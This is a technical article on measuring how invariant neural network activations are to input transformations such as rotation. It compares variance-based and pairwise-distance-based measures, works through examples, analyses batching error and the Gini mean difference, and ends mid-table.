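# Measuring invariance in neural network activations with pairwise distances instead of variance

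## How variance measures the invariance of a unit

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through layers of simple calculations that produce many intermediate values. An *activation* is any of these values, whether the output of a single unit, a feature map (the grid of numbers that a convolutional filter produces as it slides across an image) or the full vector of a layer. An activation at any depth is a function of the original input $x$, so we can write it as $a(x)$.

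Many tasks need a network that disregards certain changes to its input. A galaxy belongs to the same class whichever way up the telescope photographed it. To make this precise, fix a finite list of transformations $T = [t_1, \dots, t_m]$, for instance rotations by 0, 90 and 180 degrees. An activation is *invariant* to $T$ if, for every input $x$,

$$a(t_1(x)) = a(t_2(x)) = \dots = a(t_m(x)).$$

An activation is *equivariant* to a transformation $t$ if it changes predictably when $t$ is applied to the input, so that $a(t(x)) = t'(a(x))$ for some fixed $t'$. For example, a feature map that rotates when the image rotates is equivariant to rotation. Invariance is the special case in which $t'$ is the identity.

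Trained networks are seldom exactly invariant, so researchers want to measure how far an activation is from invariance. Variance is the obvious choice. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) based a measure on it in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*. They also proposed averaging the distances between pairs of activations instead, for cases where they thought variance might be misleading.

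### Why accuracy does not locate invariance

The most common test of invariance measures how far a network's accuracy falls when the test images are rotated. That may be all a user cares about, but Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, object that tests of this kind treat the internal features as a black box. They instead score each layer separately, on a scale where 1 is perfect invariance. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they found that invariance to small rotations, shifts and rescalings rose from about 0.11 in the shallow layers to about 0.34 in the deepest, an increase that a single accuracy figure would not show.

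*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, by Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, splits a network into a feature extractor and a classifier, and proves that the whole network can be invariant even if neither part is. For example, an extractor might pass on both what an image shows and at what angle, and later layers might then drop the angle. If the extractor is exactly invariant, everything computed from its output is too, but this isn't guaranteed when the extractor is only approximately invariant.

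A network can also classify transformed images accurately without having invariant units. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, trained image classifiers on data in which only some categories ever appeared transformed, such as by blurring or rotation. Invariant units should have made the networks robust to the same transformations in the remaining categories, but this did not happen when few categories had appeared transformed. Accuracy on those few was still close to 100%, apparently because the networks used the transformation itself as a clue to the category. A blurred training image, for example, had to belong to one of the few categories that appeared blurred. Invariance emerged only as the number of transformed categories grew.

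A stable output is ambiguous evidence of invariance. Kvinge and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, whose weights were still random, on images rotated in steps of 45 degrees. The untrained networks had much more stable final outputs but much less invariant internal features. Their outputs were probably stable because an untrained network barely reacts to its input.

These are reasons to measure activations directly. Goodfellow, Lee and colleagues (2009) did so early on in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* by comparing how often a unit exceeds a threshold on transformed versions of its inputs with how often it exceeds that threshold overall. Quiroga and colleagues saw no good justification for the choice of threshold, and a variance-based measure does not need a threshold.

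### The sample-transformation matrix

Applying $m$ transformations to each of $n$ samples gives $n \times m$ inputs to the network. The values of one activation on these inputs form its *sample-transformation matrix*, $ST$, with a row for each sample and a column for each transformation. Here is an invented example for a single unit, three images and three rotations, with the variance of each row and column in the margins.

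| | 0° | 90° | 180° | Row variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| **Column variance** | 16 | 21 | 13 | |

The variance is the sample variance, which is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean divided by one less than the number of values. For image 2, the mean is 7, the deviations are −1, −1 and 2, and the variance is $(1 + 1 + 4)/2 = 3$.

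The unit's value changes when the image rotates, and it also changes from one image to the next. Only the change under rotation counts against invariance, and in this table it is much smaller than the change between images. The variance of all nine numbers, 13.25, combines both. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues rejected the overall variance for this reason in *Measuring (in)variances in Convolutional Networks*, an earlier paper that introduced the invariance measure.

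The matrix makes it easy to keep them apart. *Transformation variance* (TV) is the mean of the row variances, and *sample variance* (SV) is the mean of the column variances. *Normalized variance* (NV) is their ratio:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(ST[i,:]), \qquad \mathrm{SV} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{Var}(ST[:,j]), \qquad \mathrm{NV} = \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{\mathrm{SV}}.$$

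For the table, TV is $(1+3+1)/3 \approx 1.67$ and SV is $(16+21+13)/3 \approx 16.67$, so NV is 0.1. The variance of this unit's activation is ten times as large across images as across rotations of the same image.

The column means are 6, 7 and 8, so rotation raises the unit's value slightly on average, and the variance of these means contributes 1 to TV. The other 0.67 arises because the same rotation affects the unit's value differently for different images. For example, going from 90 to 180 degrees raises the value for image 2 by 3 but lowers it for image 3 by 1. SV is the sum of 16, from the differences between the images' own averages (3, 7 and 11), and the same 0.67. Since the image-specific part is in both the numerator and the denominator, NV moves towards 1 as that part grows, and would be about 1 for a unit whose values were pure noise.

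### Why TV needs a normalizer

TV is easy to interpret on its own only when it is zero, which means that every row is constant and the activation is invariant on these samples. A TV of 1.67 means very little without knowing whether 1.67 is large for this unit. Quiroga and colleagues computed TV for a small convolutional network and found much lower values in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones (where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer). Values were also much lower for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, than for those trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

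A deeper reason to distrust the raw scale is that it can be arbitrary. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by 10 makes its output 10 times larger, and if the outgoing weights are then divided by 10, the rest of the network receives exactly what it did before. Jang and colleagues discard the scale of each unit for this reason. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, states the general principle that a statistic meant to describe what a model computes should not change when someone rewrites the model's internals without changing its input-output behaviour. TV fails this test, because it would rise from 1.67 to 167 if every entry in the table were 10 times larger. SV would also rise by a factor of 100, so NV would stay at 0.1.

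Quiroga and colleagues also considered other ways to combine the quantities. The difference TV − SV still depends on the scale. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, does not depend on the scale, but it fails in networks designed to keep the mean activation at zero.

NV does not fully pass Karasan's test. In the transformer networks behind language models, one can often rotate a layer's coordinate system, so that each new coordinate is a blend of the old ones, and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but generally changes the NV of individual coordinates, because blending an invariant unit with a variable one gives a coordinate of intermediate invariance.

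Dividing by SV also has a drawback, because it makes the score depend on how far apart the network places different samples. A low ratio can mean that transformed versions of a sample stay close together or that different samples are far apart. Kvinge and colleagues found this problem in a related measure, which takes the angle between activation vectors and divides it by a typical value for pairs of different images. On that measure, ordinary networks trained on rotated digits looked more invariant than networks with rotation built into their design. Without the division, the order reversed. They conjecture that the networks with built-in rotation keep rotated versions of an image closer together, while the ordinary networks push different images further apart.

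### Reading NV

An NV of 0 means the unit is exactly invariant on the samples and transformations tested. When NV is below 1, transforming a sample changes the activation less than switching to another sample does. Quiroga and colleagues call such a unit approximately invariant, though that label is generous at 0.9. They stress that NV supports only relative statements (at 0.5, the sample variance is twice the transformation variance) and that there is no proper theory of approximate invariance for deciding how low NV must be.

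When NV is 1, the two sources of variation are equal. This can result from noise, or from a dataset that already contains transformed versions of its own samples. If the "different" samples are largely rotated copies of one another, columns and rows hold much the same mix of values. When NV is above 1, the transformation affects the unit more than the sample does. Swapping the rows and columns of the example table gives an NV of 10, as expected for a unit that responds to the angle of an image but hardly to its content.

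The ratio is undefined when SV is zero, and Quiroga and colleagues settle the two possible cases by convention:

- If TV and SV are both zero, the unit is dead: it gives the same value whatever the input. They set NV to 1. Strictly speaking a dead unit is perfectly invariant, but it is no use to the network, and a score of 0 would place it among the best units. Jang and colleagues worry about the same thing and deal with it differently, by measuring each unit only on images that activate it.
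- If SV is zero but TV is not, they set NV to infinity. This sounds exotic but can nearly happen in ordinary data. If every image in a dataset has a black border, a unit that looks only at the border gives the same value for all of them. Shift or enlarge the images, and parts of the object enter the border for the first time. The unit now varies under transformation in a way it never did across the original samples.

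For a feature map, Quiroga and colleagues average TV over all positions, average SV over all positions, and then divide the first average by the second. If they took the ratio at each position first, a few positions with almost no sample variance, such as those at the border, could dominate the result.

### One peak or several

Variance measures spread around a mean, which is easiest to interpret when the values cluster around it. A distribution is *unimodal* if it has a single peak and *multimodal* if it has several. Quiroga and colleagues argue that variance-based measures rely on activations being roughly unimodal, and that this assumption can fail when a unit responds only to some classes of object.

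Suppose a unit outputs about 10 for cats and about 0 for everything else. Over a dataset that is half cats, its values form two peaks and their mean is about 5, a value the unit hardly ever takes. Some real units are somewhat like this. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that some units in a network trained on CIFAR images respond uniquely to categories a person would recognise. It also describes a unit that responds strongly to seven of the ten digits, less strongly to 3, with a gap in between, and hardly at all to 7 or 1. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) looks for class-specific units in an audio model by measuring the share of samples in each class of sound that give a unit a positive activation. But a selective unit's values do not always form separate peaks. If two equally large groups each follow a bell curve of the same width, the combined distribution has two peaks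 only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

It also matters where in the matrix the peaks occur. Compare two invented units on four images, each at rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 10, 0 |
| Cat 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 10, 0 |
| Dog | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 10, 0 |
| Car | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 10, 0 |

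Both matrices contain eight tens and eight zeros, so the two units have the same histogram of values. Unit A is a cat detector. Its values vary between samples, down each column, but are constant along each row, so TV and NV are both 0. Unit B responds to any image at 0 or 180 degrees. Its values vary within each sample, along the row, but are constant down each column, so SV is 0 and NV is infinite. A unit that fires only for cats, and only at 0 or 180 degrees, combines both patterns and has a TV and an SV of about 16.7 each, for an NV of 1.

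So modes down the columns affect SV, the normalizer, while modes along the rows affect TV, the quantity NV is meant to measure. Quiroga and colleagues give the example of a unit triggered by only some classes, which would have modes down the columns. Any distortion would therefore come from the denominator, SV, unless the unit also switches on and off as a single image rotates.

The earlier paper includes a *stratified* measure, which computes NV within each class and then averages over the classes. This removes the gap between cats and everything else from the columns without changing the rows. However, Unit A never changes among the cats, so TV and SV are both zero there, and the rule for dead units gives a perfectly invariant cat detector a score of 1 instead of 0.

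## The distance-based measures, the case for them and how to compute them

The cat detector outputs about 10 for cats and about 0 for everything else. Its variance is based on deviations from a mean that matches no actual response and that changes with the proportion of cat images. The mean is about 5 if half the images show cats and about 1 if a tenth do.

Quiroga and colleagues propose comparing activations with each other instead of with a central value. They measure the gap between a unit's values for two images picked at random. For the cat detector, the gap is about 0 if both images show cats or neither does, and about 10 if only one does. Both gaps occur between actual activations. Quiroga and colleagues conclude that averaging over all pairs avoids assuming that activations are unimodal.

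Comparing pairs also lets us choose how to score a difference. Suppose a network estimates which way a car is facing, and outputs 359 degrees for a photograph and 1 degree for a slightly brighter copy. The two estimates nearly agree, but their mean is 180 degrees, which is the opposite direction, and their variance is large. The distance measured the shorter way around the circle is only 2 degrees. Predicted labels such as "cat" and "car" have no mean, but we can score a pair as 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.

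The freedom to choose the distance is a better argument for distance-based measures than the fact that they don't need a mean. If the distance is the squared difference, the average over all pairs is exactly twice the variance, as Quiroga and colleagues show. So comparing pairs does not remove any assumption on its own, and any advantage has to come from using a different distance.

### Mean pairwise distance

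A distance function $d$ takes two activations and returns a number. Quiroga and colleagues allow any function of two real numbers, but in practice $d$ should be zero when the two values are equal and positive when they differ. Otherwise, an invariant unit might get a nonzero score, or a unit whose activation changes might score 0. The simplest choice for a single unit is the absolute difference, $|x - y|$.

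For a list of $q$ values, $D$ is the mean distance over all pairs:

$$D([v_1, \dots, v_q]) = \frac{1}{q^2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} d(v_i, v_j).$$

The invariance measures then follow the same pattern as the variance-based ones. *Transformation distance* (TD) is the mean of $D$ over the rows of the sample-transformation matrix, *sample distance* (SD) is the mean of $D$ over its columns, and *normalized distance* (ND) is their ratio:

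$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(ST[i,:]), \qquad \mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D(ST[:,j]), \qquad \mathrm{ND} = \frac{\mathrm{TD}}{\mathrm{SD}}.$$

Here is the earlier example of one unit, three images and three rotations, now with $D$ in the margins, using the absolute difference.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | Row $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Image 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 1.33 |
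| Image 3 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 0.89 |
| **Column $D$** | 3.56 | 4.00 | 3.11 | |

For image 2, the three pairs of different rotations have distances 0, 3 and 3. The double sum counts each of them twice and adds three zeros from pairing each value with itself, so the total is 12 and $D$ is $12/9 \approx 1.33$. Averaging the margins gives a TD of about 1.04 and an SD of about 3.56, so ND is about 0.29.

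The NV of the same unit was 0.1. Variance is in squared units and the absolute difference is not, so the different values don't mean that the measures disagree. The square root of 0.1 is 0.32, which is close to the ND of 0.29. But a cut-off chosen for NV should not be reused for ND.

When $d$ is the absolute difference, ND, like NV, also doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies TD and SD by 10 and leaves ND unchanged. This isn't true of every distance: if $d$ stops growing at a fixed cap, for example, the cap has to be rescaled along with the activations to keep ND the same.

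Quiroga and colleagues give rules for a zero denominator only for NV. ND needs similar rules, since SD is zero whenever a unit gives the same value for every sample. For a feature map, they average TD and SD over all positions before dividing, as they do with variance, though $d$ can also compare two whole maps at once.

An earlier measure, in *Learning robust visual representations*, used the distance between an image's activations and those of an augmented version of it. $D$ compares every version of the image with every other. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for the original image and 10 for each of three rotated copies. The average distance from the original is 10. If one of the rotated copies had been the original in the dataset, the average would be 3.3, because two of the other three versions would match it. The mean distance over the six pairs of versions is 5 in both cases.

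### Comparing activations within a batch

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values. The MNIST and CIFAR10 test sets each contain 10,000 images, which form about 50 million pairs. Quiroga and colleagues used sets of 25 rotations in most of their experiments, so the exact SD of a single unit would require 1.25 billion distances. TD requires far fewer, because 25 rotations form only 300 pairs per image, or 3 million for all the images.

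Memory is also a problem. A program can compute a variance in one pass with Welford's method, which updates a running mean and a running sum of squared deviations as each value arrives and then discards the value. This generally doesn't work for pairwise distances, because the program has to compare each new value with all the earlier ones. Keeping every value would take a terabyte for a network with 1 million activations, 10,000 images and 25 rotations, at 4 bytes per value.

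Quiroga and colleagues therefore compare only activations in the same batch, which is the group of inputs that the network processes together. To estimate SD with batches of size $b$:

1. Apply one transformation to the first $b$ samples and run the network on them.
2. Compute $D$ for each activation from its $b$ values, then discard the values.
3. Repeat for the remaining samples and average the results over the batches.
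4. Repeat for the other transformations and average again.

Estimating TD works the same way, except that each batch contains different transformations of one sample. If the batch is large enough to hold all the transformations, TD is exact and only SD is an approximation.

This procedure fills in only square blocks along the diagonal of the full table of distances between samples. With 10,000 images and batches of 8, it fills in 80,000 of the 100 million cells.

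Each batch requires $b^2$ distances per activation, and each pass has $nm/b$ batches, so $k$ activations require on the order of $b \times n \times m \times k$ operations, $b$ times as many as variance. The total running time need not be $b$ times longer, however, because both measures also require running the network on all the inputs. For example, the network performs 576 multiplications to compute one output of a convolutional layer with 3×3 filters and 64 input channels. Comparing that output with the 63 others in a batch of 64 takes much less computation.

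Quiroga and colleagues give the following figures for the memory needed to hold one batch of activations, at 4 bytes each.

| Activations in the network | Batch of 8 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 MB | 256 MB | 2,048 MB |
| 10 million | 320 MB | 2,560 MB | 20,480 MB |

The memory figures apply to both NV and ND. NV is exact at any batch size, so smaller batches can save memory without affecting the result, but for ND they mean fewer pairs. Building the full 64×64 table of distances for 1 million activations at once also takes about 16 GB on top of the 256 MB, so it is better to process the activations a few at a time.

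A program can compare more pairs than memory allows in one pass by going through the data several times, in a different order each time, and averaging the results. Each extra pass means running the network again. Quiroga and colleagues also considered a low-rank approximation, which summarises the distance matrix with far fewer numbers. They describe this as more principled, but impractical when there is a separate matrix for each of millions of activations.

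### Pairs of a value with itself

The formula for $D$ divides by $q^2$, so the mean includes the distance from each value to itself, which is always zero. In a batch of size $b$, including these self-pairs multiplies the mean by $(b-1)/b$, which is 0.875 for a batch of 8 and 0.984 for a batch of 64.

The factor cancels in ND if the passes for TD and SD use batches of the same size, as it does in the table above, where every row and column has three values. But there are often far fewer transformations than samples, and then the factor doesn't cancel. With 4 rotations per image and samples in batches of 64, self-pairs shrink TD by a factor of 0.75 and SD by only 0.984. ND then comes out 24% too low, so a unit whose values are pure noise scores 0.76 instead of 1. Using all the pairs doesn't help, because the factor for the rows is still 0.75 while the factor for the columns gets even closer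 to 1.

A leftover batch can lower TD further. Splitting 25 rotations into batches of 8 leaves one rotation in a batch by itself. That batch contains only a self-pair, so its mean distance is zero. If the program weights all four batches equally, this lowers TD by a further quarter.

The solution is to leave out the self-pairs, dividing by $b(b-1)$ instead of $b^2$, and to weight each batch by its number of pairs. NV does not have this problem because the sample variance already divides by one less than the number of values.

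### Why the order of the data matters

Comparing activations only within batches works well if each batch is a random selection of samples. But many image datasets keep each class in its own folder, and programs that evaluate a network often read the images one folder at a time. Most batches then contain a single class, so the program rarely compares images from different classes, such as a cat and a car.

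Suppose that cats are one of ten equally common classes, and that the cat detector's values also vary slightly, with an average distance of 0.2 both between rotations of an image and between two images that both show cats or both don't. A random pair of images has an 18% chance of containing exactly one cat image, in which case the distance is about 10. So SD should be about $0.18 \times 10 + 0.82 \times 0.2 \approx 1.96$, and ND about 0.1. If every batch contains only one class, the estimate of SD is 0.2 and ND is 1, the same as for noise, even though the detector is nearly invariant.

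Quiroga and colleagues give class-selective units as the reason for using distances, so the approximation's failure on these units is especially damaging. The program ends up computing something close to the stratified measure, which is designed to compare samples only within each class. NV is not affected, because the variance of a set of values doesn't depend on their order.

The order of the transformations can cause the opposite error. If a program splits 25 rotations, sorted by angle, into batches of 8, each batch covers only about a third of the circle, so the program never compares an upright image with an upside-down one. For a unit whose activation changes gradually with rotation, this makes TD too small, and the unit looks more invariant than it is.

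Shuffling solves both problems. Quiroga and colleagues suggest changing the order between passes to cover more pairs, but shuffling matters even with a single pass.

### How much accuracy batching costs

If the data are shuffled, we can calculate how much we lose by leaving out most of the pairs. Statisticians call the average of a symmetric function over all pairs in a sample a *U-statistic*, and $D$ is one if we exclude its self-pairs. Vogel, Bellet and colleagues (2019) give the sample variance and the Gini mean difference, which averages $|x - y|$, as examples in *Trade-offs in Large-Scale Distributed Tuplewise Estimation and Learning*.

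An average over only some of the pairs is an *incomplete* U-statistic. Blom introduced these in 1976. The intuition, which Leung (2024) explains in *Berry-Esseen theorems for the asymptotic normality of incomplete U-statistics with Bernoulli sampling*, is that a well-chosen subset of the terms should lose little accuracy because the terms of the full average depend strongly on one another. For instance, once we know how far a value is from a few dozen others, its distances from thousands more add little information.

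The accuracy depends on two quantities. Let $\sigma_2^2$ be the variance of the distance between two randomly chosen activations. Let $\sigma_1^2$ be the variance, from one activation to another, of the average distance to all the rest. This is large if some activations are much more isolated than others. For $n$ independent samples, a general formula in *On Finite-sample Concentration of Median of Incomplete U-Statistics* (2026) gives the variance of the average over all pairs as

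$$\mathrm{Var}(D_{\text{all}}) = \frac{4(n-2)\,\sigma_1^2 + 2\,\sigma_2^2}{n(n-1)}.$$

Shuffled batches have no samples in common, so their results are independent. To get the variance for batches of size $b$, we can therefore replace $n$ with $b$ in the formula and divide by the number of batches, $n/b$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_{\text{batch}}) = \frac{4(b-2)\,\sigma_1^2 + 2\,\sigma_2^2}{n(b-1)}.$$

The part that comes from $\sigma_1^2$ is close to $4\sigma_1^2/n$ unless the batches are tiny, so only more samples will reduce it noticeably. Larger batches reduce the part that comes from $\sigma_2^2$.

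The next table applies these formulas to three invented units. It gives the standard error of $D$ for one column of the matrix, as a percentage of the true value, using 10,000 images and the absolute difference.

| Distribution of the unit's values | All pairs (50 million) | Batches of 64 (315,000 pairs) | Batches of 8 (35,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.72% | 0.72% | 0.78% |
| 10 for half the images, 0 for the rest | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.53% |
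| 10 for 1% of the images, 0 for the rest | 9.85% | 9.85% | 9.86% |

For the bell curve, using batches of 8 requires fewer than one pair in a thousand and is almost as accurate as using every pair. Most of the error comes from having only 10,000 images.

Batching has the largest effect on the unit with two equal peaks. Whether this unit outputs 0 or 10 for an image, that value is on average 5 away from its outputs for other images, so $\sigma_1^2$ is zero. In this *degenerate* case, the average over all pairs is extremely accurate, and batches of 8 increase the error almost fortyfold, though only to about half a percent.

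The SD of the unit that fires for 1% of images is much harder to measure precisely, with or without batching, because only about 100 of the 10,000 images make it fire and the exact number varies by chance between sets of images. A more precise estimate requires more images, or at least more of the kind the unit responds to.

Pairing activations within batches is convenient, and it also gives a more precise estimate than pairing them at random. Miglioli and Awan (2025), in *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs*, note that researchers usually pick pairs at random because it is easy, even though this isn't the most efficient method. For a given number of pairs, the variance of the estimate is lowest when every observation appears in the same number of them. Batches of equal size meet this condition, because each activation appears in exactly $b - 1$ pairs. For the bell curve, drawing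 35,000 pairs at random gives a standard error of 0.82%, compared with 0.78% for batches of 8. With random pairs, the program would also have to keep activations after their batch had finished.

Vogel and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a dataset is spread over many computers and each compares only the data it holds. They found that the estimate becomes less accurate as the number of computers grows, and that redistributing the data a few times between rounds of calculation recovers much of the lost accuracy. Reshuffling batches between passes has the same effect. It divides the extra variance from batching by the number of passes, without changing the error of the all-pairs average. For the unit with two equal peaks, four passes with batches of 8 would reduce the standard error from 0.53% to 0.27%.

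A program can get much of this benefit without running the network again. SD is an average over the columns of the matrix, so the program can shuffle the samples again for each transformation and compare different pairs in each column. If a unit is nearly invariant, its columns are nearly identical, so 25 columns are almost as useful as 25 passes.

### An exact method for absolute differences

When $d$ is $|x - y|$ and each activation is a single number, sorting makes it possible to include every pair without going through them one by one. Put the $n$ values in increasing order and write $v_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest. This value is the larger member of $i - 1$ pairs, where it counts positively, and the smaller member of $n - i$ pairs, where it counts negatively. Adding up its contributions gives

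$$\sum_{i<j} |v_i - v_j| = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, v_{(i)}.$$

In the example table, the values for the 90-degree rotation are 3, 6 and 12. Their coefficients are −2, 0 and 2, so the weighted sum is $-6 + 0 + 24 = 18$. This equals the sum of the three pairwise distances, 3, 6 and 9. Doubling it and dividing by $n^2$ gives $D$ as Quiroga and colleagues define it. Dividing by $n(n-1)$ instead leaves the self-pairs out of the average.

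Sorting takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, which for 10,000 images is roughly 130,000 comparisons instead of 50 million. The result doesn't depend on the original order of the data, so it doesn't matter if the dataset is sorted by class.

The drawback is that all $n$ values of an activation have to be in memory at once. For 1 million activations and 10,000 images, one column of the matrix takes 40 GB. A single layer with 50,000 activations needs 2 GB, so one option is to measure a large network one layer at a time, which requires running it repeatedly. A row takes much less memory than a column, since 25 rotations of one image take up 100 MB even for 1 million activations.

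Shuffled batches give such small errors that the exact method is mainly useful for checking a batch-based program, or for measuring a small network where memory isn't a concern. The exact method also doesn't work for distances between vectors or feature maps, which have no natural order to sort by.

### The tmeasures library

tmeasures, short for Transformational Measures, is an open-source library for computing measures of this kind. Quiroga and colleagues first presented it with their earlier paper on variance. It works with networks built in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, and a version for TensorFlow, another such framework, is in development. Its example notebooks measure invariance to rotation in a small network trained on MNIST, and invariance to changes in brightness in a pretrained ResNet18.

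The tmeasures documentation lists modules for variance-based invariance, Goodfellow's threshold measure and same-equivariance, which means that an activation transforms in the same way as the input. No listed module is named for distances. In *Medidas de Invarianza y Equivarianza a Transformaciones en Redes Neuronales Convolucionales*, a summary of a doctoral thesis defended in 2020, Quiroga writes that the library implements all the thesis's measures, but the summary defines only variance-based ones.

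Anyone who wants to use ND will therefore probably have to write the distance calculation themselves. The library's dataset classes are a useful starting point because they can go through the sample-transformation matrix in either order, and TD and SD each need a different one.

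## What the algebra says about distances and variance

If the distance function is the squared difference, ND equals NV up to a factor that depends only on the numbers of samples and transformations. The proof is short, and it implies that any advantage of distances over variance must come from using a different distance function.

### The mean squared difference is twice the variance

Take $q$ values $v_1, \dots, v_q$ with mean $\bar v$, and write $u_i = v_i - \bar v$ for the deviation of each value from the mean. Subtracting the same number from both members of a pair doesn't change the gap between them, so

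$$(v_i - v_j)^2 = (u_i - u_j)^2 = u_i^2 + u_j^2 - 2u_i u_j.$$

Now add this up over all $q^2$ pairs, including self-pairs. The two squared terms each contribute $q\sum u_i^2$. The products contribute $-2\left(\sum u_i\right)\left(\sum u_j\right)$, which is zero because deviations from the mean always add up to zero. Dividing the total by $q^2$ gives

$$D = \frac{2}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} u_i^2,$$

which is twice the *population variance*, the version of the variance that divides by $q$ instead of $q-1$. For image 2 in the example table, with values 6, 6 and 9, the squared gaps are 0, 9 and 9. Counting each twice and dividing by 9 gives a $D$ of 4. The squared deviations are 1, 1 and 4, so the population variance is 2.

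TV and SV use the sample variance instead. A row has $m$ values and a column has $n$, so for squared distance

$$\mathrm{TD} = 2\,\frac{m-1}{m}\,\mathrm{TV}, \qquad \mathrm{SD} = 2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{SV}, \qquad \mathrm{ND} = \mathrm{NV} \times \frac{(m-1)/m}{(n-1)/n}.$$

With 10,000 images and 25 rotations, the factor is 0.96. It comes from the self-pairs, in which a value is compared with itself, and disappears if we leave them out. Quiroga and colleagues state the equivalence without this factor because they use the same symbol for both versions of the variance. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, leave out the self-pairs and write the sample variance as half the average squared difference between different members of a sample.

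There is no practical reason to compute ND with squared distance. Quiroga and colleagues point out that the variance gives the same information without the approximation that comes from comparing activations only within batches.

### What is left of the argument about peaks

Quiroga and colleagues compare all pairs of activations to avoid assuming a single peak, but with squared distance, ND equals NV. If NV assumes a single peak, so does this version of ND, and any advantage over NV has to come from the choice of $d$.

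Variance exists for any distribution with a finite second moment (meaning that the average of the squared values is finite), so the distribution does not have to be unimodal. A finite list of recorded activations always has a variance.

The other claim is that variance is harder to interpret as a typical spread around a centre when the distribution of responses has several peaks. This is true. For example, the cat detector's mean matches none of its actual responses.

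A single number for the spread can't show that the values form two clusters, whether it is computed from deviations or from pairwise distances. If half the images show cats, the detector's outputs for two random images differ by about 5 on average, but half of the pairs differ by about 0 and the other half by about 10.

Quiroga and colleagues derive the identity themselves and describe the distance-based measure as a generalization of the variance-based one. This generality is the best reply to the objection, because variance is one member of a wide family of measures, and researchers can choose another if it suits their activations better.

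Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, trace a version of this argument to the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, who held in 1912 that a measure of variability should not depend on the centre of the distribution. They also credit Gini with noting that the variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws. Gini's alternative used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, so it changed the distance as well as dropping the mean.

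### Powers of the gap

The squared difference and the absolute difference both belong to the family $d(x, y) = |x - y|^a$, with $0 < a \le 2$. The power $a$ determines how much large gaps count relative to small ones. A gap of 10 counts as much as 100 gaps of 1 when $a = 2$, as much as 10 of them when $a = 1$, and as much as about 3 when $a = 0.5$. As $a$ approaches 0, every nonzero gap counts as 1, and $D$ approaches the share of pairs whose values differ. This limit is not useful for a unit with even slight noise, because almost every pair of values differs and ND is close to 1.

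Multiplying all activations by a constant $c$ multiplies TD and SD by the same factor, $|c|^a$. ND therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the activations for any member of the family.

ND values for different powers $a$ aren't directly comparable, but taking the $a$-th root of ND puts them on a common scale. The results for the example table of three images and three rotations are below.

| Power $a$ | ND | $a$-th root of ND |
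|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The roots are close for a general reason. Suppose the values in every row have the same distribution as the values in every column, except that their spread is scaled by a factor $r$. Every typical gap is then $r$ times as large along a row as down a column, so ND is $r^a$ and its root is $r$ for every power. The choice of power matters only if this condition fails, which can happen in two ways.

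Rotation can change a unit's response much more for some images than for others. Suppose that it doesn't affect the response to half of the images, but gives a standard deviation of 10 for each of the rest. Averaging the variances and taking the square root gives 7.1, while averaging the standard deviations gives 5. Raising the standard deviations to a higher power before averaging gives more weight to the images for which the unit is least invariant. This may be desirable if rare failures matter, but a few unusual images can then determine the score.

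The second is that the rows and columns have different shapes, for instance if a unit's values form one peak under rotation but several across images. Several peaks alone are not enough to make the power matter. If a unit outputs only two different values, every power gives the same ND, because all the nonzero gaps are the same size and this size cancels in the ratio.

### The Gini mean difference

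With $a = 1$, the mean pairwise distance estimates the *Gini mean difference*, the expected absolute difference between two independent draws from a distribution. Some authors halve it and call the result the Gini deviation.

There is a useful way to rewrite it. Let $F(t)$ be the share of values at or below a threshold $t$. The chance that two random values fall on opposite sides of $t$ is $2F(t)(1 - F(t))$, and adding this up over all thresholds gives the Gini mean difference:

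$$E|X - X'| = 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F(t)\,(1 - F(t))\,dt.$$

Mohammed (2026), in *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?*, includes this formula among several equivalent ones. The formula connects ND to the older approach of Goodfellow and colleagues, who counted how often a unit exceeds one chosen threshold. With the absolute difference, TD measures how often two transformed versions of an image fall on opposite sides of a threshold, added up over every possible threshold, so there is no need to choose one.

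#### How far it can differ from the standard deviation

The ratio of the standard deviation to the Gini mean difference depends only on the shape of a distribution, since shifting or rescaling the values leaves it unchanged. Mohammed shows that for continuous distributions the ratio is at least $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.87$, which only the uniform distribution reaches, and that it has no upper limit.

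| Distribution of values | Standard deviation ÷ Gini mean difference |
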